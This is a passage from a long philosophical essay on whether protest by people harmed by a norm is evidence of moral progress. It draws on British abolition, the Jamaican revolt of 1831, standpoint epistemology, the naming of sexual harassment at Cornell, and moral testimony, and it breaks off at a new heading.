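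### Joint commitment and "We"-reasoning

If Britons knew that the trade was wrong, something other than ignorance must have kept them from opposing it. Tam thinks it was a social norm, as the philosopher Margaret Gilbert understands the term. On Gilbert's account, a group has a norm when its members have jointly committed themselves to a principle of action. Each has expressed a readiness to be bound along with the others, and everyone knows this. Going along with a practice can be enough to express that readiness. The members then think of themselves as a "we", and each feels entitled to expect the others to conform.

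Such a norm differs from a moral principle in two ways. First, it depends on expectations. People have a duty to wear black to a funeral only where others expect it, but murder would be wrong even if everyone expected it. Second, it applies only within a group, whose members owe it to one another to conform. Chinese families who bound their daughters' feet did not think that foreigners had a duty to do the same.

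The account is meant to explain why people act against both their conscience and their interests. Tam borrows an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Under segregation, many Southern restaurants and hotels turned away Black customers whose money they wanted. White people expected this of one another, and an owner who served Black customers would have looked disloyal. Some of these businesses later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forced all of them to change at the same time.

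Tam thinks fear of punishment does not fully explain such conformity. Someone with an empty bottle and no recycling bin nearby may hesitate to throw it in the rubbish even when nobody is watching. In Kuran's account of sudden protest, people who reject a rule wait because going first is risky. In Gilbert's account, they may also feel they would be letting the others down.

Tam calls the remedy "We"-reasoning, in which members of a group argue with one another, as members, about what their shared commitments require. They might say that a practice has drifted from those commitments, or that the group has always misunderstood them. Outsiders have the moral standing to condemn the practice but lack the social standing to tell the group what it has committed itself to.

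She argues that this is how the British campaign worked. Before the 1770s, national honour had included the sanctity of property and the wealth of the Atlantic trade. Abolitionists argued that inhumanity dishonoured Britain, rather than telling their readers to put humanity above honour. Granville Sharp, one of the campaign's founders, called slavery a "national sin", and Hannah More's 1788 poem presented it as an insult to the empire. Campaigners referred to the planters as "colonials", as if they were hardly British. Both sides claimed to defend British freedom, by which merchants meant free trade and abolitionists meant freedom from arbitrary power.

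A court ruling helped the abolitionists win that dispute. In 1772 Lord Mansfield ruled in the case of James Somerset, whose owner wanted to ship him out of England. Tam says Mansfield held that English law could not make a man into property. Brown, interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the ruling only stopped owners from sending slaves out of the country, but the public took it to mean that the common law did not recognise slavery. On either account, Britons could now regard slavery as a colonial corruption of their own law.

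The case came to court because Somerset had run away. Tam accepts that Mansfield would not have ruled as he did if slaves had not kept resisting, and says that the two kinds of reasoning worked together. She also concedes that a group whose members are all ignorant, or all timid, cannot start a change on its own. So "We"-reasoning can explain how a moral claim spreads through a powerful group, but the claim may have to come from outside.

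The older idea of honour can be an example of the bias of power, since Britons who held it saw their glory in a trade from which Britain profited. Tam points out that most of the nation shared the idea, including people who owned no slaves. But Brown describes a conspiracy of silence in the empire, because slavery benefited everyone except the enslaved. When a whole nation mistakes its advantage for its honour, its members find the mistake hard to notice because everyone they talk to makes it too.

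### Honour as a cause

In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had already centred an account of moral change on honour. He argues that duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and the Atlantic slave trade all ended when people's idea of honour changed, long after they had heard the moral arguments. Such changes can happen very quickly. In one conservative district south of Beijing, 99 per cent of women had bound feet in 1889 and 94 per cent in 1899, but by 1919 none did.

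The historian David Brion Davis, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, distinguishes three roles for honour in Appiah's account of abolition. Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery, which made slavery a matter of national reputation. The new industrial towns competed to send the earliest or largest petition. Workers came to feel that slavery degraded all manual labour, including their own. In the last months before emancipation, 1.5 million people signed petitions.

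According to Tam, Appiah treats honour as an emotion strong enough to make people act on what they know, but Tam herself thinks a group's honour gives its members a real reason to act.

Davis thinks honour helps explain the campaign but rejects it as the single cause. He also denies that the moral arguments had stayed the same. Philosophers from Aristotle to Locke had accepted or defended slavery, and many Britons first met arguments against it only in the late eighteenth century. Quakers, Methodists and a new culture of compassion then brought about what he calls a virtual revolution in moral perception. If Davis is right, Britons learned something about right and wrong, as Anderson says, but they learned much of it from preachers and pamphlets.

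If the explanation from honour is right, the process is also a poorer guide to whether its result was progress, because a nation can redefine its honour in any direction. Brown says in the 80,000 Hours interview that European powers later used their reputation for having abolished slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa. The appeal to honour therefore helped to justify another injustice after helping to end slavery, and it did not require Britons to find out what Africans wanted in either case.

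### Black abolitionists in Britain

Some Africans did tell them, including Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, both former slaves who belonged to a group of Black campaigners in London called the Sons of Africa. In 1783 Equiano told Sharp about the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown more than 130 captives overboard and whose owners then claimed insurance for the loss. Cugoano published a book against slavery in 1787, and Equiano published his autobiography in 1789.

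Tam acknowledges this work but thinks it cannot make the movement democratic in Anderson's sense. Black abolitionists were a small minority. Cugoano wrote as an African and did not try to join a united British voice. He also demanded an end to slavery itself, while the movement asked only for an end to the slave trade.

But Cugoano's being an outlier also counts in favour of listening to him, if the question is who had the better judgement about the norm. In 1787 he, a man who had been enslaved, was asking for what the movement as a whole came to support much later. Parliament abolished colonial slavery 46 years after his book. Sharp also wanted to attack slavery directly, though he had never been enslaved, so people did not have to be victims to reach this view.

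The British public learned of resistance at sea indirectly. Clarkson bought shackles and thumbscrews in a Liverpool shop to show to audiences, along with a device for forcing open the mouths of captives who refused to eat. Even without the captives present, anyone who saw the device could infer that they had refused food, and often enough for shops to stock it.

Tam makes a good argument against explaining the campaign by such resistance. Slaves have rebelled throughout history, so their rebellions cannot explain why Britain changed between 1787 and 1807. This is right about timing, but a constant cause can still be necessary. A spark explains when a grass fire starts, but the fire could not have happened without dry grass. Resistance gave the campaigners much of what they reported, and other events explain why people began to listen.

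### What moved Parliament

For many years the main alternative to a moral explanation was economic. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher and other historians later showed that the slave system was still expanding when Britain banned the trade. Drescher called his book *Econocide* because he thought abolition came close to economic suicide for an important part of the British economy. Most historians now reject the simple version of Williams's theory, as Davis and Brown both report.

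Brown's own explanation begins with the American Revolution. As he tells 80,000 Hours, British writers mocked American slaveholders for demanding liberty, and Americans blamed British merchants for bringing the slaves, though neither side meant to free anyone. But these accusations treated slavery as shameful, so people could gain moral credit by opposing it. After Britain lost the war, some of its people wanted proof of national virtue. Signing a petition offered that proof and required almost no sacrifice, since few signers owned slaves or knew anyone who did.

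The campaigners then needed luck in Parliament. The ministry formed after the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806 happened to include several old opponents of the trade, and it lasted about a year. In 1832 an electoral reform, passed for other reasons, brought in members who were more open to abolitionist lobbying.

The United States did not need a popular campaign to make the same legal change. Congress banned slave imports three weeks before the House of Commons voted in 1807. *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010) explains that activists fought no major battle over the ban and that most Southern planters favoured it.

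### The Caribbean revolts

Historians disagree about how much revolts in the colonies contributed to abolition. The revolution that began in Haiti in 1791 seems to have both hindered and helped the campaign. A Christianity Today review of a history by Adam Hochschild says the revolts of the 1790s hardened opposition in Parliament, while HistPhil counts resistance by enslaved people among the reasons the movement later revived. Both can be true, since a revolt may frighten legislators at first and later persuade them that slavery is unsafe. Davis thinks Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery in the French colonies also helped, because Britain could then claim moral superiority over its enemy by banning the slave trade.

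The link is clearer for emancipation. At the end of 1831 enslaved people in Jamaica rose under Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist preacher. Around 900 enslaved people and 14 planters had died by the time the revolt was crushed, according to the Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions*, and the authorities executed more than 300 others. They hanged Sharpe on 23 May 1832. A week later Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition, and it passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833.

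That sequence alone proves little, but there is also some statistical evidence. The draft paper *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan 2024) compares members of Parliament for 192 English and Welsh boroughs. Members were more likely to support abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where there had been revolts. It estimates that the revolts account for 37 to 43 votes.

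The proposed mechanism is financial. After a large revolt in Jamaica, the price of slaves fell, exports dropped and the colony spent more on soldiers and police. Owners in Britain then had an asset that was losing value and hard to sell, so compensation became attractive. They eventually received £20 million, about 5 per cent of Britain's GDP. Candidates who had pledged to support abolition did no better in the exposed boroughs, but many unpledged members elected there voted for it. Leon-Ablan infers that the owners chose members they could trust and then pressed them for abolition on terms that favoured owners.

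The Portuguese historian João Pedro Marques argues in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery* that most Western emancipation laws did not follow a revolt, and that where one did, historians have often reversed cause and effect. The Jamaican revolt partly supports him. Before it began, rumours had spread among the slaves that the king had already freed them, so the campaign in Britain helped to cause the revolt, which then helped the campaign.

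If Leon-Ablan is right, the revolt hastened emancipation without correcting anybody's moral judgement. On this account, the owners changed sides because slaves had become a bad investment, and would presumably have changed back if prices had recovered. Contention would then have caused progress, but not through the process that gives Anderson a reason to trust the result.

### What happens to the four claims

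The modest form of the claim that contention causes progress still holds. The boycott and the petitions were also contention, though by people the norm did not burden. The evidence that contention by the enslaved themselves caused progress is fairly good for the abolition of slavery in 1833 but much weaker for the abolition of the slave trade in 1807.

Tam's history hardly affects the claim that contention is evidence of progress. It concerns what moved Britons, and people can be moved by something other than the best evidence. A captive who starves himself on a slave ship shows what the trade is like for him, whether or not any member of Parliament hears of it.

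The case weakens the claim that nobody can justifiably call a change progress without contention by the people affected. A Quaker in 1787 who had read a surgeon's account of the hold of a slave ship had ample reason to think ending the trade would be an improvement. A defender of the claim could reply that captives had been resisting for centuries by then, so the condition was already met. But if resistance at any time or place is enough, nearly every cruel institution meets the condition, and it no longer distinguishes well-tested changes from badly tested ones.

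The British campaign counts most strongly against the claim that only contention by affected people can make a change count as progress. Enslaved people had little direct part in passing the Act of 1807, and almost everyone in this debate, including Anderson and Tam, calls the Act progress. A defender of the claim would have to say either that the Act was not progress or that enslaved people's hunger strikes at sea counted as participation in British politics.

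### Speaking for other people

Unlike enslaved people, allies could vote, or at least petition those who did, and they could speak to other Britons as Britons. They could also pass on evidence of refusal, as Clarkson did with his device from Liverpool. A well-informed ally could correct the public about the cruelty of the trade nearly as well as a victim could.

Allies were much worse at saying what should replace slavery. Brown observes that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. Even Anthony Benezet, who came closest, did not report what slaves had told him. Nearly all the abolitionists expected freed people to go on working much as before.

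The campaign's emblem shows the same limit. It was a seal, produced by the potter Josiah Wedgwood's firm, of a slave who asks, "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" The words claim equality, but the man is kneeling. In the portrait at the front of his autobiography, Equiano sits upright in a gentleman's coat, holding a Bible and looking at the reader. The two images illustrate Anderson's distinction between pity and respect very well.

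The government first proposed that slavery be followed by a twelve-year apprenticeship. The abolitionists in Parliament got the term reduced, then accepted the shorter apprenticeship, along with the payment to the owners, to get the Act passed. This may have been the best bargain available, but the people who would serve the extra years had no say in it, and the former slaves received no compensation.

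An ally's mistakes are also harder to correct than those of an ordinary representative. A client can dismiss a lawyer who settles for too little, and union members can vote out their leaders. Enslaved people in Jamaica could not dismiss Wilberforce, and most would never have learned what he had said on their behalf. Equiano, living in London, could at least contradict an abolitionist in print. An ally can therefore stand in for the people affected much better when they can find out what the ally is saying and answer back.

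## What people harmed by a norm are placed to know

The British abolitionists rarely asked enslaved people what should replace slavery. How much they missed by not asking depends on what enslaved people knew that they did not. Anderson assumes they missed a lot. Tam notes that one of Anderson's reasons for wanting the powerless to take part in moral inquiry is that they understand their own condition better than the powerful do. Philosophers have developed and debated this idea under the name "standpoint theory".

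The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces standpoint theory to Hegel and Marx, and to the idea that people on the margins of a society can have a "double vision" of it. A housemaid has to know her employer's habits and moods as well as her own life, while the employer can get by knowing little about hers. From the 1970s, feminist writers applied this idea to women, and later writers extended it to race and disability.

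### Position, achievement and advantage

Standpoint theorists make three claims that are easy to confuse. They hold that what people know depends on their social position, that people achieve a standpoint by working for it together, and that on some questions disadvantaged people can know more because of their position.

In the philosopher Briana Toole's formulation, whether someone is in a position to know certain propositions depends on social facts about that person. Those facts need not involve oppression. *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich, 2025) gives the example of night workers, who learn much the same things about sleeping during the day and finding coffee shops closed in Seattle as in Kansas City. In 1974, the sociologist Dorothy Smith used the idea to criticize her own discipline, arguing that its methods missed much of what women knew about family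 life.

A standpoint differs from a social position because it has to be achieved. Nancy Hartsock, whose 1983 essay did most to found the feminist version of the theory, followed Marx in thinking that a ruling group's picture of society is "both partial and perverse", and that everyone else has to struggle to see past it. Alison Wylie describes a standpoint as a critical awareness of one's position and of how it affects what one knows. Alison Jaggar, another early theorist, wrote that asking women who live under male dominance what they believe does not reveal a feminist standpoint, any more than a survey of workers would reveal the standpoint of the working class. Her conclusion matters a great deal for value surveys, which also ask people what they believe.

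The controversial claim is that being harmed by a norm gives people an advantage in understanding it. Sandra Harding argued that inquiry that starts from the lives of marginalised people produces accounts that are "less partial and distorted". Patricia Hill Collins described Black women as "outsiders within". Those who worked as maids in white households saw white families up close without belonging to them, and could compare what the families professed with what they did.

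Milanovich tests these distinctions on an example that Toole invented. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, and Janie, who does not, have classes on the top floors of a college. Elsabeth has to wait for the lift, and then for somebody to open the doors that have no automatic button. When the college sends out a survey on accessibility, Janie answers that things seem fine to her, while Elsabeth says the building is inaccessible and lists what would improve it. Elsabeth plainly knows more about the building's accessibility, but Milanovich denies that Elsabeth has a standpoint, because she learned all this just by moving around the building.

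By working with others, she might also learn that transgender students need toilets they can use safely, and that her shame about her body comes from other people's ideals. She might also notice how little she has asked for. She is unlikely to propose that the college tear down and rebuild the building, because she has a fair idea of what colleges will pay for and which requests they laugh at.

Standpoint theorists disagree about whether outsiders can achieve a standpoint. Collins thought that the Black feminist angle of vision was unavailable to others, while Harding thought that men could do feminist work from women's lives. If only the people whom a norm harms can achieve the standpoint, and nobody can learn much of importance without it, then everyone else has an excuse for ignorance, as Tilton (2024) shows in *That's Above My Paygrade*. Tilton's example is Kate Manne's *Down Girl*, a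 book about how misogyny keeps all women in their place. Manne wrote mainly about straight white women, and explained that from her own privileged position she would inevitably make a mess of writing about other women.

Tilton replies that men can achieve feminist standpoints if they put in the work. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, agrees, and compares the process to the training of a doctor or a mechanic. On this view, people harmed by a norm start with an advantage. Toole borrows a definition of advantage from the study of disagreement, where one person has an advantage over another on a question if she is more likely to be right about it because she has more evidence or handles the evidence better. The advantage is therefore a matter of degree and can fail in a given case. This definition also makes the abolitionists' ignorance of what enslaved people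 wanted look like a failure to find out, at least for those, like Benezet, who knew people who had been enslaved.

### Facts, experience and moral judgement

Whether being harmed by a norm helps people understand it depends on what they are trying to know. The tenants who had to wait for muddy water could know how the rule worked, such as which days the well was foul and which householders let them go early. They could also know what it was like to stand there with a thirsty child, and they could judge that the rule was wrong.

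People harmed by a norm have a real but uneven advantage in knowing how it works. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists the topics on which theorists claim this advantage: whether some event is an instance of oppression, what oppression is like, what causes it, and how to resist it. The claim is strongest for instances. A woman in a philosophy department has usually seen more of its sexism than her male colleagues have, and has had more reason to keep track. The claim is weaker for causes, which may be far from anyone's daily life. A doctor, rather than the tenants who had the fevers, traced the illness to the well. An enslaved field hand in Jamaica knew exactly what the driver punished, but had no means of knowing how the price of sugar in London affected his chances of being sold.

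People harmed by a norm have nearly exclusive knowledge of what that harm is like. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025) builds on the philosopher Laurie Paul's account of transformative experience, in which a person learns what something is like only by living through it, and her sense of who she is changes as a result. Others can gradually learn part of this from testimony, but never all of it. People who rely on imagination alone do worse, and can either overestimate or underestimate the harm. *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (Chamberlain 2024) mentions evidence that people who neither have Down syndrome nor know anyone who does tend to underestimate how good life with it can be. A kind outsider who only imagines such a life may therefore pity people who don't need pity, and miss what does trouble them.

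Philosophers disagree about the moral judgement. Lidal Dror argues that oppression is wrong mostly because of how people are treated, for instance unequally or with their freedom curtailed, and that anyone can establish this. He imagines Jane, a white expert who knows every fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States but does not know how it feels. Dror sees no reason to think that she understands the workings of American racism any less well as a result. Vanello replies that the feeling is part of the wrong. Someone who has been abused has to go on living as a person to whom this happened and fit it into the story of her life, which hurts. When she describes that pain, she is describing an aspect of the wrong itself. Vanello points out that nobody would think of replacing a Holocaust survivor's testimony with a historian's, though the historian may know far more about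 how the Holocaust came about.

Each of them seems right about different norms. Anyone can read the inequality in a law that denies women the vote. But when a manager humiliates his staff with jokes, most of the wrong lies in how the jokes affect them, and an observer who does not know that effect has very little evidence to judge by.

Even where experience matters most, it rarely settles the moral question alone. A burglar in prison knows better than the judge what prison is like, but that doesn't make him the better judge of whether burglars should go there, because the answer also depends on the people he robbed. *Standpoint Moral Epistemology* (Dular, 2023) makes the much stronger claim that marginalised people have an overall advantage in moral knowledge, because they tend to be better at gathering evidence, telling relevant considerations from irrelevant ones, weighing them, and using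 moral concepts. This can only be a claim about tendencies, since Toussaint Louverture had been enslaved himself and still compelled other people to stay on the plantations.

### How sexual harassment got its name

Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University for eight years. An eminent scientist there would jiggle his crotch beside her desk and brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in the lift and kissed her. She started taking the stairs. She developed back and neck pain, and her right thumb went numb. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and left. When she applied for unemployment insurance, the investigator asked why she had left her job. Wood was ashamed and did not know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the office rejected her claim.

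The philosopher Miranda Fricker took this story from a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller and made it the central example of what she calls hermeneutical injustice. People with power disproportionately shape a society's stock of concepts, so it can lack the ones other people need to make sense of what is happening to them. In Wood's case there were words for flirting and for rape, but none for what the scientist had done.

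In Brownmiller's account, Wood took her story to Lin Farley, who was teaching a course at Cornell on women and work. Farley's students had already been telling one another about unwanted advances in their summer jobs. The women found that every one of them had been through something similar and none had told anyone. In 1975 they planned a public meeting and needed a word for the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but none of these covered the whole range from remarks to assault, and then somebody suggested "harassment".

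Vanello explains that each woman in such a group has an emotional response to certain events but can't say what justifies it. By comparing events, the women find recurring features, such as a man with power over the woman's job, persistence after she has made her reluctance plain, and bad consequences for her if she objects. They can then say what they were responding to. People who had been harassed did most of the work of developing the concept, but once it exists, anybody can learn it. A passenger who has never suffered harassment can see a man rub himself against a woman on a bus and recognize at once that he is harassing her.

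Wood's case shows that a person can have one of the three kinds of knowledge without another. Before she met Farley's group, she knew how the harassment worked well enough to avoid the lift, and she knew what it was like. She probably felt that it was wrong, though Vanello doubts that she could have said so. She did not know that her kind of experience was common, or that her employer might be answerable for it.

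A missing concept may not explain Wood's silence. Brownmiller says that Wood was embarrassed, and a woman who had a word for the scientist's behaviour might still not have told a stranger in a benefits office about it, especially if she expected him not to believe her. But the embarrassment and the missing concept probably reinforced each other, because people are more easily ashamed of something that seems to have happened only to them.

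Chamberlain also argues that people may have good grounds for a moral judgement long before they can state them. He cites experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about odd but harmless acts. Most condemned the acts at once, could not say why, and stuck to their verdict. Chamberlain takes this to show that being unable to give reasons is normal. The experiments also show that people can be sure something is wrong when it has harmed no one, so feeling sure is not enough to show that an act is wrong. The women at Cornell had stronger grounds because, when they compared notes, they found a pattern in other people's conduct that led to lost jobs, and outsiders could check it.

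### When members of the group disagree

People harmed by the same norm often disagree about it. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, inspired by W. E. B. Du Bois, proposes deferring to the majority view among the people concerned. Bright distrusts the claim that a standpoint has to be achieved. He fears that, in practice, people will count as having achieved one when they agree with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think", and that the educated will then announce what the marginalised believe without asking them.

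Bright's argument relies on a theorem of Condorcet's, the same Condorcet whose timetable for emancipation went so wrong. Suppose that an odd number n of people vote on a yes-or-no question, independently of one another, and that each has a probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent, so a large group can be very reliable even when its members are only slightly reliable. If each voter's chance is only 40 per cent, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. And if the voters all took their opinion from the same preacher, the majority is only as reliable as that preacher.

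Milanovich focuses on the case in which p is low. Marginalised people are exposed to propaganda and pseudoscience like everyone else, and a leader bound by the majority's view could not challenge either. Milanovich also thinks Bright misreads the claim about achievement. A standpoint is an analysis that people keep revising, and if it does not fit the experience of the group's members, it fails by its own standard.

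That is a fair reply, but it leaves open who decides whether the analysis fits, and the educated may be deciding again. The theorem also shows a trade-off that neither side can avoid. Women who meet every week to compare experiences may each become more likely to be right, but they certainly become less independent of one another. The gain in accuracy can easily outweigh the loss of independence, as it seems to have done at Cornell, but a group can also talk itself into a shared mistake.

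### Whether partial views can correct bias

Standpoint theorists criticise the powerful for seeing the world from their own social position, but then recommend the view from another position, that of the people harmed. This looks inconsistent to a critic. If partiality is a fault, the harmed share it, and if it is not, the planters were not at fault for seeing the world as planters.

Milanovich answers that nobody sees the social world directly, and that a standpoint was never meant to be free of perspective. This removes the inconsistency, but it leaves open why one partial view should correct another. Anderson's account of power gives a reason. She argues that the planters' errors lasted because nobody could make them listen. Enslaved people's views were partial too, but they heard the planters' opinion of slavery every day and could be whipped for misjudging the planters.

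The advantage of people harmed by a norm is therefore comparative, and limited to matters they have had to pay attention to. They also have interests of their own, which may lead them to exaggerate. Nor does hardship reliably improve how people think. The philosopher José Medina argues that oppression tends to foster intellectual virtues, such as humility and open-mindedness, and that privilege tends to foster the corresponding vices. Engelstad (2025) replies in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression* that members of marginalised groups are disposed to many of the same vices as everybody else, and that oppression can add others. For example, people who are convinced that nothing will ever change have little reason to find out how it could.

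### Accepting the norm that harms one

The most serious difficulty is that people sometimes endorse the norm that harms them. They may have false consciousness, meaning mistaken beliefs that help keep the norm in place. Or they may have an adaptive preference, meaning they have stopped wanting something because they cannot get it. Either can occur without the other. For example, a woman may see that the rules shut her out of a trade and still have stopped wanting to enter it.

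Dror (2021), in *Oppression, False Consciousness, and Emancipation*, concludes that understanding oppression requires theory that goes beyond the views of the oppressed. Milanovich borrows an example of this problem from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. A woman in rural India whose partner beats her has come to believe, after talking it over with her community, that such violence is a normal and even natural part of life between men and women. So although conversation among people in the same position produced a new concept at Cornell, it can also reinforce an existing excuse for mistreating them.

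Farley's students were away from the men they were talking about, and most of them could find other jobs. The woman's neighbours, by contrast, have to go on living with their husbands, and some of them may have beaten their own wives or seen their sons do it. People are freer to question a norm when they can imagine living without it and when those who enforce it are absent. This gives at least a rough way to judge whether a discussion is likely to uncover something or hide it.

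The charge of false consciousness is also dangerous, because outsiders can use it to overrule anyone who disagrees with them. Samuel Cartwright in effect made this charge when he attributed escapes from slavery to a disease. Supporters of bans on the Muslim headscarf sometimes say that women who wear one have merely adapted to male authority. The philosopher David Borman, whom Chamberlain discusses, holds that those women are best placed to say whether a ban would free or oppress them.

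One safeguard is to look for evidence of false consciousness other than the disagreement itself, such as what people do when their options change. Many slaveholders believed that their house servants were content, and were astonished when the same servants left for the approaching Union army. The servants had been waiting for a chance to leave, and had not been deceived about slavery. Their earlier silence would have looked the same if they had been content.

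False consciousness is also a better reason to doubt contentment than complaint. The beliefs that hold a norm in place make people say it is fair, but are unlikely to make anyone say it is unbearable, particularly at some risk to herself. False consciousness is therefore a strong reason to distrust a survey in which tenants say the rule about the well suits them, but a much weaker reason to distrust tenants who object to it. Complaints can still be wrong for other reasons.

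### Who speaks for the group

Even if a group has reached a standpoint, outsiders usually hear it from a few people. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has criticised activists and academics for their common habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group. *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* (Berkowitz 2020) quotes him on his unease at the call to "listen to the most affected". In his experience, people usually respond by asking a colleague who shares some trait with refugees to speak, and seldom by telephoning a refugee camp. Táíwò, a professor and the American son of Nigerian immigrants, has often been the colleague asked.

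Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022) summarises Táíwò's view that this kind of deference caricatures marginalised people, gives disproportionate power to the elite among them, and weakens relations between people engaged in a common cause. Táíwò calls the general process elite capture, in which the best-placed members of a group take control of benefits or attention meant for all of it. They may do this without intending to. When a norm keeps most people out of a discussion, those who get in are likely to be the ones it has harmed least.

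Equiano is an example of the problem, even though he had every claim to be heard. He could address the British public because he had bought his freedom and wrote excellent English, which hardly any enslaved person in Jamaica could have done. In the 1770s, when he was already free, he helped choose slaves for a plantation on the Mosquito Coast of Central America. He knew a great deal that Wilberforce did not, but his knowledge of what field workers wanted after emancipation was somewhat indirect.

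Táíwò's criticism is compatible with most of standpoint theory. As Milanovich observes, Táíwò's remark that people might learn more from the rooms they never enter than from anything said inside is a claim about how position shapes knowledge. He objects to treating a person's membership of a group as if it were the group's considered view, which is already inconsistent with standpoint theory's claim about achievement.

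### Taking a moral claim on trust

Many philosophers think that a listener should not simply believe a spokesperson who says that a norm is wrong, even if the spokesperson is representative and well informed. Dular (2017), in *Knowing Better, Reasoning Together*, discusses Alison Hills's example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Most people find this odd, though they wouldn't if she had asked the same friend about the weather. Hills explains that Eleanor does not understand why eating meat is wrong, and couldn't give the reason in her own words or apply it to a slightly different case. Dular's explanation is that the stakes are higher for moral beliefs, for other people as well as for the believer, so they need better support.

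Chamberlain describes a conversation with a man he calls Nick, during a philosophy course in an English prison. Nick said that in several years the prison had never offered him a boiled egg, and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him but still cannot fully explain why it is an injustice. He supposes that going without something so ordinary must be humiliating for someone who has already lost control of nearly everything, but he can't judge how humiliating. In an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, a man called Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. When the women he lives with tell him that three of their flatmates are sexist, he would be foolish to wait to believe them until he could see it for himself.

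Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, distinguishes pure from impure deference. A listener defers purely when he lets the speaker do his moral reasoning for him, and impurely when he relies on her because she knows more of the non-moral facts. Fileva thinks there is a presumption against pure deference, but not impure deference, because each person is expected to play a part in governing a moral community. Good reasons can overturn this presumption.

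Much of the deference to harmed people that seems pure is probably impure. Chamberlain offers Nick's egg as a pure case, but Nick mainly lacks knowledge of how it feels to go without one for years in a cell, which is a fact about experience. If he knew it, he could most likely work out the injustice for himself. The same goes for Peter, who has the right principle but overlooks the behaviour it applies to. A listener can take a harmed person's word for how a norm works and what it is like to live under it, since her advantage is greatest there. He can treat her judgment that the norm is wrong as a strong reason to reconsider his own.

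Chamberlain similarly recommends that philosophers start by trusting the people who make a claim, then examine it with them. But that trust can lapse. If Peter's flatmates only ever accused men who were not white, he would have to consider whether a familiar racist stereotype was influencing them before he acted.

People who protest also do more than ask others to believe them, as a witness does. They ask others to stop what they are doing, or to explain why they should not have to. The people they address can meet that demand properly only by giving reasons, so it draws them into moral reasoning, which Eleanor's friend let her avoid.

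### What recruiting individuals leaves out

An organiser who recruits people affected by a norm and questions them individually can learn a good deal about how it works and what living under it is like, as the college did from Elsabeth. But if a standpoint is something people achieve together, recruiting them does not by itself give her one, however carefully she chooses them. This is true whether an elicitation panel is drawn from a single affected group or from the whole population.

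The benefits office in Wood's case asked someone with direct experience of the problem a relevant question and wrote down her answer. If it had questioned a hundred women in her position, it might have recorded personal reasons for all of them, and a clerk who added up the answers would have had a more precise figure but still no sign of a common cause.

Unlike the claimants, the women at Cornell could hear one another's answers. They also had time, privacy from their employers, and a purpose of their own, which was to do something about Wood's case. They decided for themselves what the question was, and they could reject a word that did not fit. An organiser could provide some of these conditions by bringing people together before asking them anything and by letting them rewrite the questions. It would be harder to provide the purpose, because people who come at her invitation to help with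 her project may never ask what they would want from a project of their own.

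## Whose protest counts as evidence

The women at Cornell compared their experiences, named their grievance and organised against it. Many white Southerners did much the same after 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. They formed Citizens' Councils, adopted the slogan "massive resistance" and complained that a distant court was imposing rules on communities it did not understand. If protest by affected people is evidence that a norm is wrong, these Southerners' protest seems to be evidence against desegregation.

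The symmetry objection is that people who lose a privilege are affected too, and they also complain, refuse to comply and disrupt. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson says that when hundreds of thousands of people organise against slavery, this is very strong evidence that slavery is not something people can will together. But millions of white Southerners rejected abolition and went to war to prevent it. By the same reasoning, their resistance would be very strong evidence that abolition is not something people can will together either.

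### People who lose a privilege

Slaveholders used many of the same methods as abolitionists. They petitioned, published and held meetings. After the Jamaican revolt of 1831, planters and their supporters wrecked the chapels of missionaries they blamed for it. They also made moral claims. Ryrie (2015), in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes how some Protestants attacked slavery more and more forcefully while others defended it "ever more idealistically". More than a quarter of a million Confederate soldiers died in the Civil War, so willingness to suffer for a cause does not distinguish abolitionists from their opponents.

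The organised opponents of women's suffrage included many women. In Britain the novelist Mary Ward helped found the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League in 1908, which collected over 300,000 signatures. Its members argued that women had their own influence in the home, charity and local government, and would lose it by entering national politics. In 1895 Massachusetts held a non-binding vote, open to women, on whether women should vote in town and city elections. About 22,000 women voted yes and fewer than a thousand voted no. But most eligible women stayed at home, as the anti-suffragists had urged, so each side could claim that women agreed with it.

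In early 1964, people on both sides of the dispute over school desegregation in New York City held protests. In February about 460,000 pupils, most of them Black or Puerto Rican, stayed out of school for a day to demand desegregation. In March more than 10,000 people, mostly white mothers, marched across the Brooklyn Bridge to oppose a plan to move children between schools.

Anderson therefore needs a reason to give some protests more weight than others. Her criterion must not beg the question, which is the standard she set for any test of progress. It fails if it admits only protests that the person applying it already agrees with.

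### Counting only the less powerful

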